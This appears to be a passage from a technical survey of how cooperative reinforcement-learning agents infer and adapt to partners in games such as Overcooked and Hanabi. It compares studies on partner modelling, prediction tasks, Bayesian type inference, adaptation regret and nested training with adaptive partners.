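In a second experiment, the researchers trained an agent on longer episodes of 600 steps. In half of these episodes, a new partner replaced the old one at a random moment. They then tested the agent in three kitchens, switching its partner at step 300 from one that was faster at filling to one that was faster at serving.

The team's rate of soup production recovered after the switch. On average, the agent had the first partner spend most of its time filling and the second most of its time serving. Its hidden states also moved towards those it had when it spent a whole episode with the second kind of partner. The agent could therefore revise its assessment without a memory reset. However, it had trained with such switches, so the experiment does not show how an agent would cope if it had always kept the same partner for a whole episode during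 training.

In a third experiment, the ego agent was blind to everything except its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding. The partner only prepared ingredients, a job the ego agent could not change. Partners differed in how often they acted at random, rather than in speed. In testing, the ego agent met six new partners, three that acted at random at most 10% of the time and three that did so at least 90% of the time.

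| Blind agent | Soups per episode |
|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
| Recurrent, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| No memory | 1.08 |

We can learn little about partner inference from the lowest score, because an agent that sees only its own square needs a memory just to know what it has already done and whether there is likely to be soup in the pot. Comparing the two recurrent agents is more informative and shows that varied partners helped a great deal.

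But varied partners could have helped in two ways. The agent may have inferred how reliable its partner was, perhaps from how often it found a soup ready, or it may have learned one routine that worked tolerably with everyone. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe the result as emergent partner modelling, but they report no probe for these agents, and average soup counts cannot distinguish the two explanations. Showing that the agent did more of the cooking itself with unreliable partners would have been better evidence of partner modelling.

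### Learning to predict the next state

Cross-Environment Co-Play, Zhang and colleagues' method for combining varied partners with varied kitchens, adds a prediction task instead of giving the ego agent control over its partner. The 18 partners in the population are an early, a middle and a late checkpoint from each of six self-play runs.

At each step, the agent's recurrent network summarises the history so far in a list of numbers, $z_t$. The policy uses $z_t$ to choose an action, and a separate part of the network uses $z_t$ and that action to predict the next state. Training maximises

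$$J(\pi_{\text{ego}}) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t^{\text{ego}})\big]$$

where $J$ is the average return over partners and kitchens, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task. Unlike E3T's policy, this one never receives the prediction, but it shares the summary that the prediction task has shaped.

Knowing the partner makes the prediction more accurate. Suppose the partner is holding an onion at a pot. A fully trained partner drops it in with probability 0.9, and a barely trained one does so with probability 0.1. If the two are equally common, a network that cannot tell them apart does best by predicting 0.5, which gives an average loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. A network that knows which partner it has can lower this to about 0.33. The prediction loss therefore gives the agent feedback at every step on how well it has identified the partner, whereas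 the reward for a soup may arrive long after the evidence.

Zhang's group checked what the agent had learned to predict by comparing the partner's current position with its position in the predicted next state. The agent predicted the movements of artificial partners well above chance. It also predicted people's movements above chance, although it had never trained with people. Its predictions were more accurate for people who scored higher, and the researchers suggest that skilled players are easier to predict.

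### Finding the partner's training stage

To test whether the summary $z_t$ reflected the partner's skill, the researchers fitted a linear classifier at each time step to predict whether the partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint. For one example agent, accuracy was above chance throughout the episode and rose over time. An agent trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation, the self-play method of Jha and colleagues, did not show this pattern.

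In that comparison, the self-play agent had neither the partner population nor the prediction task, so either could have caused the difference. Zhang and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy for an agent trained with the same partners but without the prediction task, which would have shown the cause.

Zhang's group also applied the classifier to games with people. Participants whose play it labelled "late" had the highest average self-reported experience with the Overcooked video game, on a scale from 1 to 5. The group says the match between label and experience was loose, but it is still notable because the classifier had been fitted only to artificial partners. However, familiarity with the video game is not the same as skill at this simplified version. Comparing the labels with how quickly each person worked would have tested more directly whether the classifier measures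 skill.

### Different actions in the same state

The behavioural evidence is stronger. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the ego agent is holding an onion, the upper pot contains two onions and the right-hand pot contains one. The agent could drop its onion into the right-hand pot straight away, or turn to the upper pot and complete a soup.

The agent tended to use the right-hand pot with a well-trained partner, which it could expect to bring another onion, according to Zhang and colleagues. With a less trained partner, the agent more often went to the upper pot, which ensured that at least one soup would start cooking. In Cramped Room, another example agent more often moved out of the way of a partner from an early checkpoint.

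Each of these cases comes from one agent in one state, and the researchers picked them because the differences were large. They also ran a broader test with all eight of their agents in the five standard kitchens. For each state that an agent had visited more than ten times with partners of every stage, they measured the mutual information between the agent's action and the partner's stage:

$$I(A; Z \mid s) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{z} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, z)\,\big\|\,\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

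Here $z$ is the partner's training stage (not the summary $z_t$), $\pi(\cdot \mid s, z)$ is how often the agent takes each action in state $s$ with partners at that stage, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average over the three stages. The mutual information is zero if the agent behaves the same way with partners at every stage. If it chose the right-hand pot 40% of the time with early partners, 60% with middle ones and 80% with late ones, and otherwise chose the upper pot, the mutual information would be about 0.06. The highest possible value is $\ln 3$, about 1.10.

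Small differences can arise by chance, so the researchers shuffled the stage labels 1,000 times and recalculated the measure each time. For every agent in every kitchen, the real value was significantly higher than the shuffled ones.

Unlike the pot counts and role changes in earlier studies, this test rules out a static policy, which would score no higher than the shuffled data. The agents must therefore have used their memory, and what they remembered must have been related to their partner's training stage.

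However, an agent could pass the test without judging its partner's skill. Partners from early checkpoints move more erratically, for example, so an agent that kept its distance after any erratic move would behave differently with them. The test also doesn't show whether the changes in behaviour produced more soup. Erasing the information about training stage from the agent's summary, then counting the soups, would test both points.

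### What explains the results with people

In Zhang's study, 73 people played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Cross-Environment Co-Play earned a significantly higher average return with them than each of the five baselines did. They rated it the most adaptive and said it was less frustrating and got in their way less than the baselines.

| Agent | Trained in many kitchens | Trained with varied partners | Extra training signal for the ego agent |
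|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | Yes | None |
| Maximum Entropy | No | Yes | None |
| CoMeDi | No | Yes | None |
| PACE | No | Yes | Bonus for identifying the partner |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | Yes | No | None |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | Yes | Yes | Predicting the next state |

Every baseline differs from Cross-Environment Co-Play in at least two columns. Cross-Environment Cooperation also had varied kitchens, so they can't be the only cause of the difference between the two agents, but the varied partners or the prediction task could explain it. Removing only the prediction task lowered scores, but the researchers tested that version only with other artificial agents.

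Even a clean comparison would not show that inferring skill caused the improvement, because predicting the next state also teaches the network how kitchens work, and practice with many partners exposes the agent to unfamiliar situations. Either could help an agent without any estimate of its partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand how the prediction task helps, and that the agent's summary captures a partner's broad skill level rather than its specific intentions.

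PACE's lower score is not good evidence against explicit partner identification either. The partner is always in view in these two kitchens, so the bonus can add little.

### What makes inference arise

The two studies point to different causes. Mon-Williams and colleagues emphasise influence over the partner, while Zhang and colleagues emphasise varied partners and prediction.

| | Mon-Williams and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
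|---|---|---|
| How partners differ | Speed at each of two jobs | Training run and training stage |
| Direct control over the partner's job | Yes | No |
| Prediction task | No | Yes |
| What a classifier could read from memory | Speed at each job | Training stage, in one example agent |
| Evidence that the agent acted on it | It assigned partners to their faster job | It acted differently in the same state, in all eight agents |

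Zhang's agents adapted without direct control, and Mon-Williams's adapted without a prediction task, so neither is necessary. Both studies used varied partners and situations in which the partner's ability changes what the ego agent should do. Control over the partner's job is one way to create such situations, and the choice between two half-filled pots is another.

Varied training partners and a memory are not always enough for an agent to adapt to a new partner, though. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* describes networks with long memories that trained on recordings of other agents learning to play with 80 different partners. The networks' scores with new partners did not improve from one episode to the next. Supplying the partner's actions or replacing the main memory with a recurrent one made little difference, and a longer history helped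 only a little in some kitchens.

These networks learned only from recordings, whereas the agents in the other two studies could try an action with a partner and see what followed. In several kitchens, the test also left little room for adaptation to raise the score. With the most self-sufficient partners, the trained networks scored 40 in four of the six kitchens, but an agent that acted at random scored between 35 and 40. The failure is more informative in one of the larger kitchens, where the trained networks delivered so many wrong orders that their average score was below zero and worse than that of random play.

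The best evidence on prediction comes from single-player tasks. Kuo and colleagues trained pairs of recurrent agents with nearly the same network, one on reward alone and the other also to predict observations and rewards. In simple tasks, both played almost optimally, but the predicting agent's memory was closer to the correct belief. An agent can therefore act well even when its memory stores its belief in a form quite unlike the standard one.

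In harder tasks, prediction also improved the agent's play. In one task with eleven levers, one of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the size of its reward identified the good lever, so 0.3 meant lever 3. The agent trained on reward alone learned to pull the eleventh lever first but did not consistently use this information. The agent with the prediction task learned the best strategy. This makes it plausible that prediction also helps with partners, especially when information is hard to interpret or getting it means giving up reward, but the experiment included no partners.

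### Leaving the inference to the network

If an agent learns its own representation of the partner, the designer does not have to decide in advance whether skill, capabilities or conventions matter most. The agent can keep whatever affects the reward, combine several properties, and update the representation at every step. Unlike Ni's specialists and the TALENTS policy, it can also learn to give up some reward to gain information about the partner.

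The drawback of a recurrent agent is that nobody can directly read its estimate of its partner. With PECAN, a designer can see that the agent has labelled a person "low" and can replace the label to see what changes. With a recurrent agent, the designer must first fit a probe, then establish that the agent relies on the information the probe extracts. Neither Mon-Williams's group nor Zhang's group altered the agent's memory to check this. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a related experiment in which an agent would start with the hidden state from an earlier game with the same partner, to test whether it adapts faster.

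An explicit partner label can also change what else an agent learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained self-interested agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with simple strategies drawn at random, and had to infer from play which kind of opponent it faced. The agents learned to adjust to their opponent within a game and ended up cooperating with one another. When the researchers revealed the opponent's identity at the start, the agents ended up defecting.

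Weis and colleagues explain that an agent that learns about its opponent during the game can be influenced, and that two such agents push each other towards cooperation. The label removed this influence because the agents no longer needed to learn about each other. Players in Overcooked share a reward, so their interests don't conflict, but an agent that gets a skill label from the start may still have less reason to watch its partner closely.

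## Partners unlike those in training and partners who change

An agent bases its estimate of its partner, whether a label or a pattern in its memory, on experience with its training partners. A new partner may resemble none of them. Recognising even a familiar kind of partner takes time, and people change how they play in response to the agent.

### When beliefs about a partner become correct

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies agents that start with a list of possible partner types. A type is any program that takes the history of the game and returns a probability for each action, so a type can learn. The agent updates its belief in each type from the partner's actions and plans ahead using those beliefs.

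The first result concerns a partner whose type never changes. If that type is on the agent's list, and the agent gives every listed type a nonzero initial probability, updating by Bayes' rule eventually makes its predictions arbitrarily accurate. The result sets no limit on how long this takes.

An agent can predict its partner accurately without knowing the partner's type. Suppose two kinds of partner both cooperate for as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, the first kind stops cooperating for good with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5. An agent that always cooperates predicts its partner perfectly but never learns which kind it has. Even if the agent defects and the partner stops cooperating, a belief of 1/2 that the partner is the second kind rises only to 5/6.

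Bayes' rule can break down when the partner changes type. Suppose that at each step the partner is randomly either a type that always plays A or one that always plays B. Once the agent has seen both actions, each type has probability zero and the rule divides zero by zero. Adding the probabilities that each type gave to the observed actions, instead of multiplying them, recovers the correct half-and-half mixture.

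However, adding the probabilities that each type assigns to the partner's actions, instead of multiplying them, can give the wrong answer for a partner that never changes. If the partner always plays A, and the other listed type plays A half the time, the two totals grow in a ratio of 2 to 1, so the belief in the true type settles at 2/3 however long they play. Albrecht and colleagues proved that adding gives correct beliefs if, in the long run, the types stop choosing the same actions and stop acting at random. Skill levels are unlikely to meet that condition, since beginners and experts both carry onions to the pot. The fixed-share rule in TALENTS is a compromise that multiplies but returns a little weight to every type.

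The same study compared ten ways of setting the agent's initial beliefs about its partner's type in 78 small repeated games. The agent's list of possible types always included the true one. The agent often identified its partner's type within three to five rounds, but its first few actions had already changed how the partner played, so the initial beliefs still affected its payoffs much later. A skewed training population can cause a similar problem. When Sriraman and colleagues gave every convention equal weight in training, returns rose by up to 40% with test partners spread evenly across the conventions.

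### When wrong types do no harm

An agent can succeed even when every partner type on its list is wrong. Suppose a task ends when the agent and its partner choose the same direction, and the partner alternates left, right, left, right. The agent's list has one type that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict the partner's second move, so the agent finishes by then.

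If the only type on the list goes right, left, right, left, the agent always chooses the opposite direction to its partner and never finishes the task, though it expects to at every step. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list critical because it can trap the agent in a loop where it believes its actions will complete the task but only other actions would.

They then compared an agent whose types may be wrong with an ideal agent that always knows its partner's type. The first three guarantees below also require that the list not be critical.

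| What the agent does | What follows |
|---|---|
| It chooses only actions that could really lead to completion | If the ideal agent has some chance of completing the task, so does this one |
| It enters only states that the ideal agent might enter | If the ideal agent is certain to complete the task, so is this one |
| It chooses only actions that the ideal agent might choose | Both complete the task with the same probability, provided neither puts a value on speed |
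| It moves between equivalent states with the same probabilities as the ideal agent | Both have the same probability of completing the task within any given time |

Under all of these conditions, the types' predictions about the partner can be wrong as long as the errors do not lead the agent into bad choices. This fits the finding of Lauffer and colleagues that an agent can ignore differences between partners with the same best responses. But the guarantees cover whether a team finishes a task, not how many soups it delivers. Checking the conditions also requires knowing the partner's true type, so a designer can do it only for known partners.

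### Confident labels and cautious averages

An agent that infers its partner's type compares the listed types only with one another. It may be 99% sure that its partner is "skilled" even when that type fits poorly, because the other types fit worse.

The earlier example with skilled and unskilled partners shows how inferring skill can lower the score when a partner is unlike those in training. Suppose a quarter of training partners are skilled, so the best static response is to work alone. The agent then meets an expert who always walks the other way round the kitchen. Sharing the work with this partner earns 0, and working alone earns 6. The agent updates its belief only on how often its partner heads for the pot, and the expert does this as often as any skilled partner. The agent therefore comes to believe that sharing the work is best and earns 0, while the static response would earn 6.

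After one trip to the pot, the agent's belief that its partner is skilled rises from 0.25 to 0.57, which is enough for the agent to start sharing. After three trips it is 0.96. The team earns nothing, and each new observation makes the agent more confident in this false belief. An agent that ignored the evidence and worked alone would earn 6 per round.

But a common best response is not always cautious. If half the training partners had been skilled, the common best response would have shared from the start and also earned nothing. A policy trained to maximize its minimum payoff would work alone and earn at least 5 with all three kinds of partner, but it would give up 4 points a round with the skilled partners it trained with.

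Some methods reduce the risk by not committing to one type of partner. According to Ni and colleagues, MESH builds its strategies from clusters of recorded games between people, then combines them based on how well each explains the partner's recent actions. They also describe PALM, which represents the partner as a list of numbers and keeps adjusting the list using data from earlier play, so it does not have to choose a type from a fixed set.

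An agent can also test whether a type is plausible. In a method from Albrecht's group, the agent samples action sequences from the type and scores how well each one fits the type's predictions. If the partner's real actions score very differently from the samples, the agent rejects the type. If it rejects every type, it can try new ones or fall back on a safe default, such as the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

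With suitable scores, this test was almost always right about partners whose behaviour did not depend on the agent. It often failed to reject wrong types for adaptive partners, because the agent's own play never created the situations in which the true type and the wrong one would have acted differently. Detection improved when the agent acted at random, but an agent that acts at random in a cooking task delivers little soup.

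### Scoring the time it takes to adapt

An agent that learns about a stranger may play badly at first and well later, so its score in the first game says little about how it adapts. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, proposed a measure that covers both. The adaptation regret of agent $i$ with partner $j$ over $T$ games is

$$R_T(i,j) = T\,C^*_j - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C^t_{ij}\right]$$

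Here $C^*_j$ is the best score that any agent could get with that partner, and $C^t_{ij}$ is the agent's score in game $t$.

Which of two agents has the lower total regret can depend on how long the partnership lasts. Suppose the best possible score is 24. One agent scores 15 in every game, while another starts at 8 and improves by 4 points each game until it reaches 24. The steady agent has the lower regret over two games, at 18 against 28, but the improving agent has the lower regret over ten, at 40 against 90.

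With a fixed set of partners and a fixed number of games, the agent with the lowest average regret also has the highest average total score, because $C^*_j$ does not depend on the agent. Minimising adaptation regret is therefore the same as finding a common best response with a memory that lasts across games. For the same reason, the choice of $C^*_j$ matters little. Nekoei and colleagues used 25, the maximum score in Hanabi, and report that other choices did not change their overall findings.

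They tested five kinds of Hanabi agent, all with recurrent networks. The simplest used independent Q-learning, which treats the partner as part of the environment. The most sophisticated used Off-Belief Learning, which discourages agents from interpreting each other's past actions through private conventions. Each agent then continued to update its parameters while playing with each of five fixed partners.

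Adapting well took millions of games. In one set of test partners, the Off-Belief agent scored 24 with partners trained the same way but between 0 and 9 with the other four. With the most varied set, it and the Q-learning agent started at the same level. The Q-learning agent was ahead after 20,000 games, but the Off-Belief agent had overtaken it by 200,000. Coordinating well with partners trained by the same method therefore did not lead to quick adaptation to partners trained by other methods.

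No person will play 20,000 games while an agent learns their habits. But as Nekoei and colleagues point out, none of these agents had been trained to adapt quickly, so the result shows only that retraining is slow. By contrast, PACE adapts within a few episodes without retraining.

The choice of test partners also affected the results. Nekoei's group required each partner to score highly with at least one other agent, since a partner that acts at random reveals little about adaptation. They also wanted partners to play differently from one another, and measured this as

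$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{average score between different partners}}{25}$$

$D$ is 0 if every pair gets a perfect score and 1 if every pair scores zero. The three sets had values of 0.48, 0.62 and 0.78. Each set included an Off-Belief partner, which helps explain the Off-Belief agent's high final score. The benchmark required every partner to be strong, so it measures adaptation to conventions but not to beginners, and it cannot show whether estimating skill would help.

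### Training against partners who adapt

The partners in Nekoei's work never changed, whereas a person adjusts to the agent while the agent adjusts to them. Two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side have this problem. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Loftin and Oliehoek proved in 2022 that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games. A designer therefore has to assume something about how partners adapt.

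Biswas and colleagues assume that partners reason in levels, and train agents one level at a time:

1. Level-0 agents are hand-written cooks that each always make one recipe.
2. Level-1 agents train with the level-0 cooks. They learn to work out which recipe their partner is making and to help with it.
3. The level-2 agent trains with a set of level-1 agents. Their parameters stay fixed, but they have memories, so they respond to what the level-2 agent does.

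Only one level learns at a time, which stops partners from developing a private code together. By comparison, agents that learned together succeeded in every episode with their training partners but in only 19% of episodes with unfamiliar partners.

The main test used a version of Overcooked with three recipes. Each recipe needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen, so neither cook can finish it alone. The cooks had 40 steps to make any one dish and played five episodes together, with no way to talk. The researchers trained six network designs, some existing and some new, all with memory. They trained each design separately with level-0 partners and with level-1 partners. The table shows success rates with ten new level-1 partners.

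| Network design | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| LIAMx: predicts the partner's observations and actions; remembers earlier episodes | 35% | 92% |
| Generalist: recurrent, with no explicit partner model | 53% | 87% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| NestRL's own design | 63% | 82% |
| LIAM: as LIAMx, but forgets earlier episodes | 50% | 70% |
| LILI: summarises the previous episode | 44% | 68% |

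Training with adaptive partners mattered more than the choice of what to infer about a partner. It raised the success rate of every design, by 19 to 57 percentage points, and the plain recurrent network reached 87% without an explicit model of its partner.

The comparison favours nested training, however, because the test partners came from the same procedure as its training partners. Each design also had its own level-1 test partners, so small differences between designs mean little.

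The agents' behaviour explains why training with fixed partners fails. The level-1 agent learned to wait until its partner revealed a recipe, and committed second in 85.5% of episodes with level-0 cooks. Two agents that have learned to wait may never start. The level-2 agent learned to break this deadlock by committing first. It did so in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 23% to 46% for agents trained with fixed partners. When it led, its partner adopted its recipe 84% of the time. The same problem may have lowered the scores of the paired Fictitious Co-Play agents in Gessler's experiment, since each had learned to follow.

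In a harder version, each partner could make only two of six recipes. The level-2 agent learned to pick up one ingredient and watch the partner's response. Partners that could use the ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those that could not. If the ingredient was wrong for the partner, the agent switched in 61% of episodes, but only 21% of those ended in success. Its overall success rate was 77%, so it probably relied heavily on what it remembered from earlier episodes. The other designs had success rates of 28% to 41%, but Biswas's group trained them only with fixed partners in this version.

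A language model, GPT-6.1, also took part without training for the task. It succeeded in 89% of episodes when partners could make every recipe, since they could follow whatever it chose. When partners could make only two recipes, its success rate was 33% overall, rising from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth. General reasoning was enough to lead a capable partner, but the model was slow to discover what a limited partner could do.

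Nested training also helped in a foraging game, where both players must stand next to the same fruit and pick it together. The level-2 agent succeeded in 86% of episodes with new adaptive partners, compared with 58% for the best alternative. It succeeded in 94% of episodes with fixed partners, although it had trained only with adaptive ones.

Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and with PACE. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE ($p = 0.024$). The success rate rose over the five episodes with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. This rise is evidence of adaptation, which PECAN's published averages could not provide. People rated NestRL as more adaptive and felt less rushed with it. The study does not separate the effect of the agents' network designs from that of their training partners, and PACE improved greatly with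 nested training in simulation.

### Leading a partner to a better convention

An agent that always follows will accept a poor convention even when its partner knows a better one. ConventionPlay, the method of Sriraman and colleagues, avoids this by training the agent with both stubborn and adaptable partners.

Leading helped most in a simulated assembly task, where two workers build an object by applying tools in order. Five tool sequences produced finished objects, which differed in value. With adaptable partners, ConventionPlay earned 53.7% of the maximum reward, while a Fictitious Co-Play agent earned 14.5% and no other method reached 9%. The other agents often waited for their partner to commit first.

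Trying to lead a partner that doesn't adapt wastes time. Sriraman's group puts the loss at 0 to 5% with fixed partners, although ConventionPlay scored 7 points below the best alternative in one version of the assembly task. In another experiment, partners adapted for a limited number of steps and then repeated their last action. ConventionPlay's advantage grew the longer they adapted. Leading therefore makes sense when conventions differ in value and the partner is likely to respond.

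ConventionPlay steers its partner towards a convention the partner already knows. *From Following to Leading* (Benjamin Li, 2026) goes further by examining agents that model how a teammate learns and shape that learning so that the teammate acquires a better convention. Such an agent needs information about how quickly its partner learns. A skill label does not record this, since two beginners may improve at very different rates.

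Two level-2 agents can also clash. Each leads and expects its partner to follow, so they could commit to different recipes and each wait for the other to give way. Mu and colleagues found a similar failure when agents with the same depth of reasoning played together. An agent for general use would have to recognise when its partner is leading, even if it usually leads.

### What the studies tested

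The table compares the main studies of partner inference and adaptation. "Same kind" means the same procedure produced the test and training partners. The last column shows whether the baselines had memory of their partner's past actions.

| Study | Game | Artificial test partners | Human proxy | People | Memory in the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zintgraf and colleagues | Treasure hunt, Chicken | Same kind | No | No | With and without |
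| Lou and colleagues, PECAN | Overcooked | None | Yes | 15 | Probably none |
| Yan and colleagues, E3T | Overcooked, football | Yes | Yes | 20 | None in the main one |
| Nekoei and colleagues | Hanabi | Same kind and other algorithms | No | No | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues, PACE | A cooking game, poker | Same kind | No | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, TALENTS | Overcooked | Held-out agents | No | 119 | Unclear |
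| Mon-Williams and colleagues | Overcooked | Same kind | No | No | With and without |
| Ni and colleagues | Overcooked, signalling game | Same kind | No | No | Probably none |
| Zhang and colleagues | Overcooked, foraging | Yes | Yes | 73 | Yes, for PACE at least |
| Sriraman and colleagues | Matching, meeting and assembly games | Same kind and hand-written | No | No | Yes |
| Biswas and colleagues | Overcooked, foraging | Same kind | No | 25 | Yes |

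The studies that compared agents most carefully rarely included people, and those that did often had weaker baselines. All five studies with people used some version of Overcooked, and only two of them, by Zhang's and Biswas's groups, clearly included a baseline with memory. The evidence that inferring something about a human partner beats a common response with memory therefore comes from very few experiments.

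Overcooked also makes some kinds of inference unnecessary. In the standard kitchens, both cooks can see everything, so neither has to work out what the other knows. They make one dish over and over, which leaves few strategies to tell apart. *From Following to Leading* introduces ChefBench, an extended version of the game that produced much more varied strategies than earlier versions. Human teams did substantially better in it than teams of artificial agents, a gap that may have gone unnoticed in the simpler kitchens.

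Fukushima and colleagues found a gap between expected and actual failures when pairs of people played Hanabi, a game with hidden information. The gap fell to 16.4 percentage points when people played with artificial partners, and to −0.6 when simple rule-based agents played each other. Those agents mostly played cards they knew to be safe, so games between them would not have shown how much people read into a hint.

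The human studies are also short. Most people played each agent for a few minutes, and no study in the table followed anyone for weeks. A household robot's partner may start as a beginner and become an expert, but no experiment has tested whether an estimate of skill would track that improvement.
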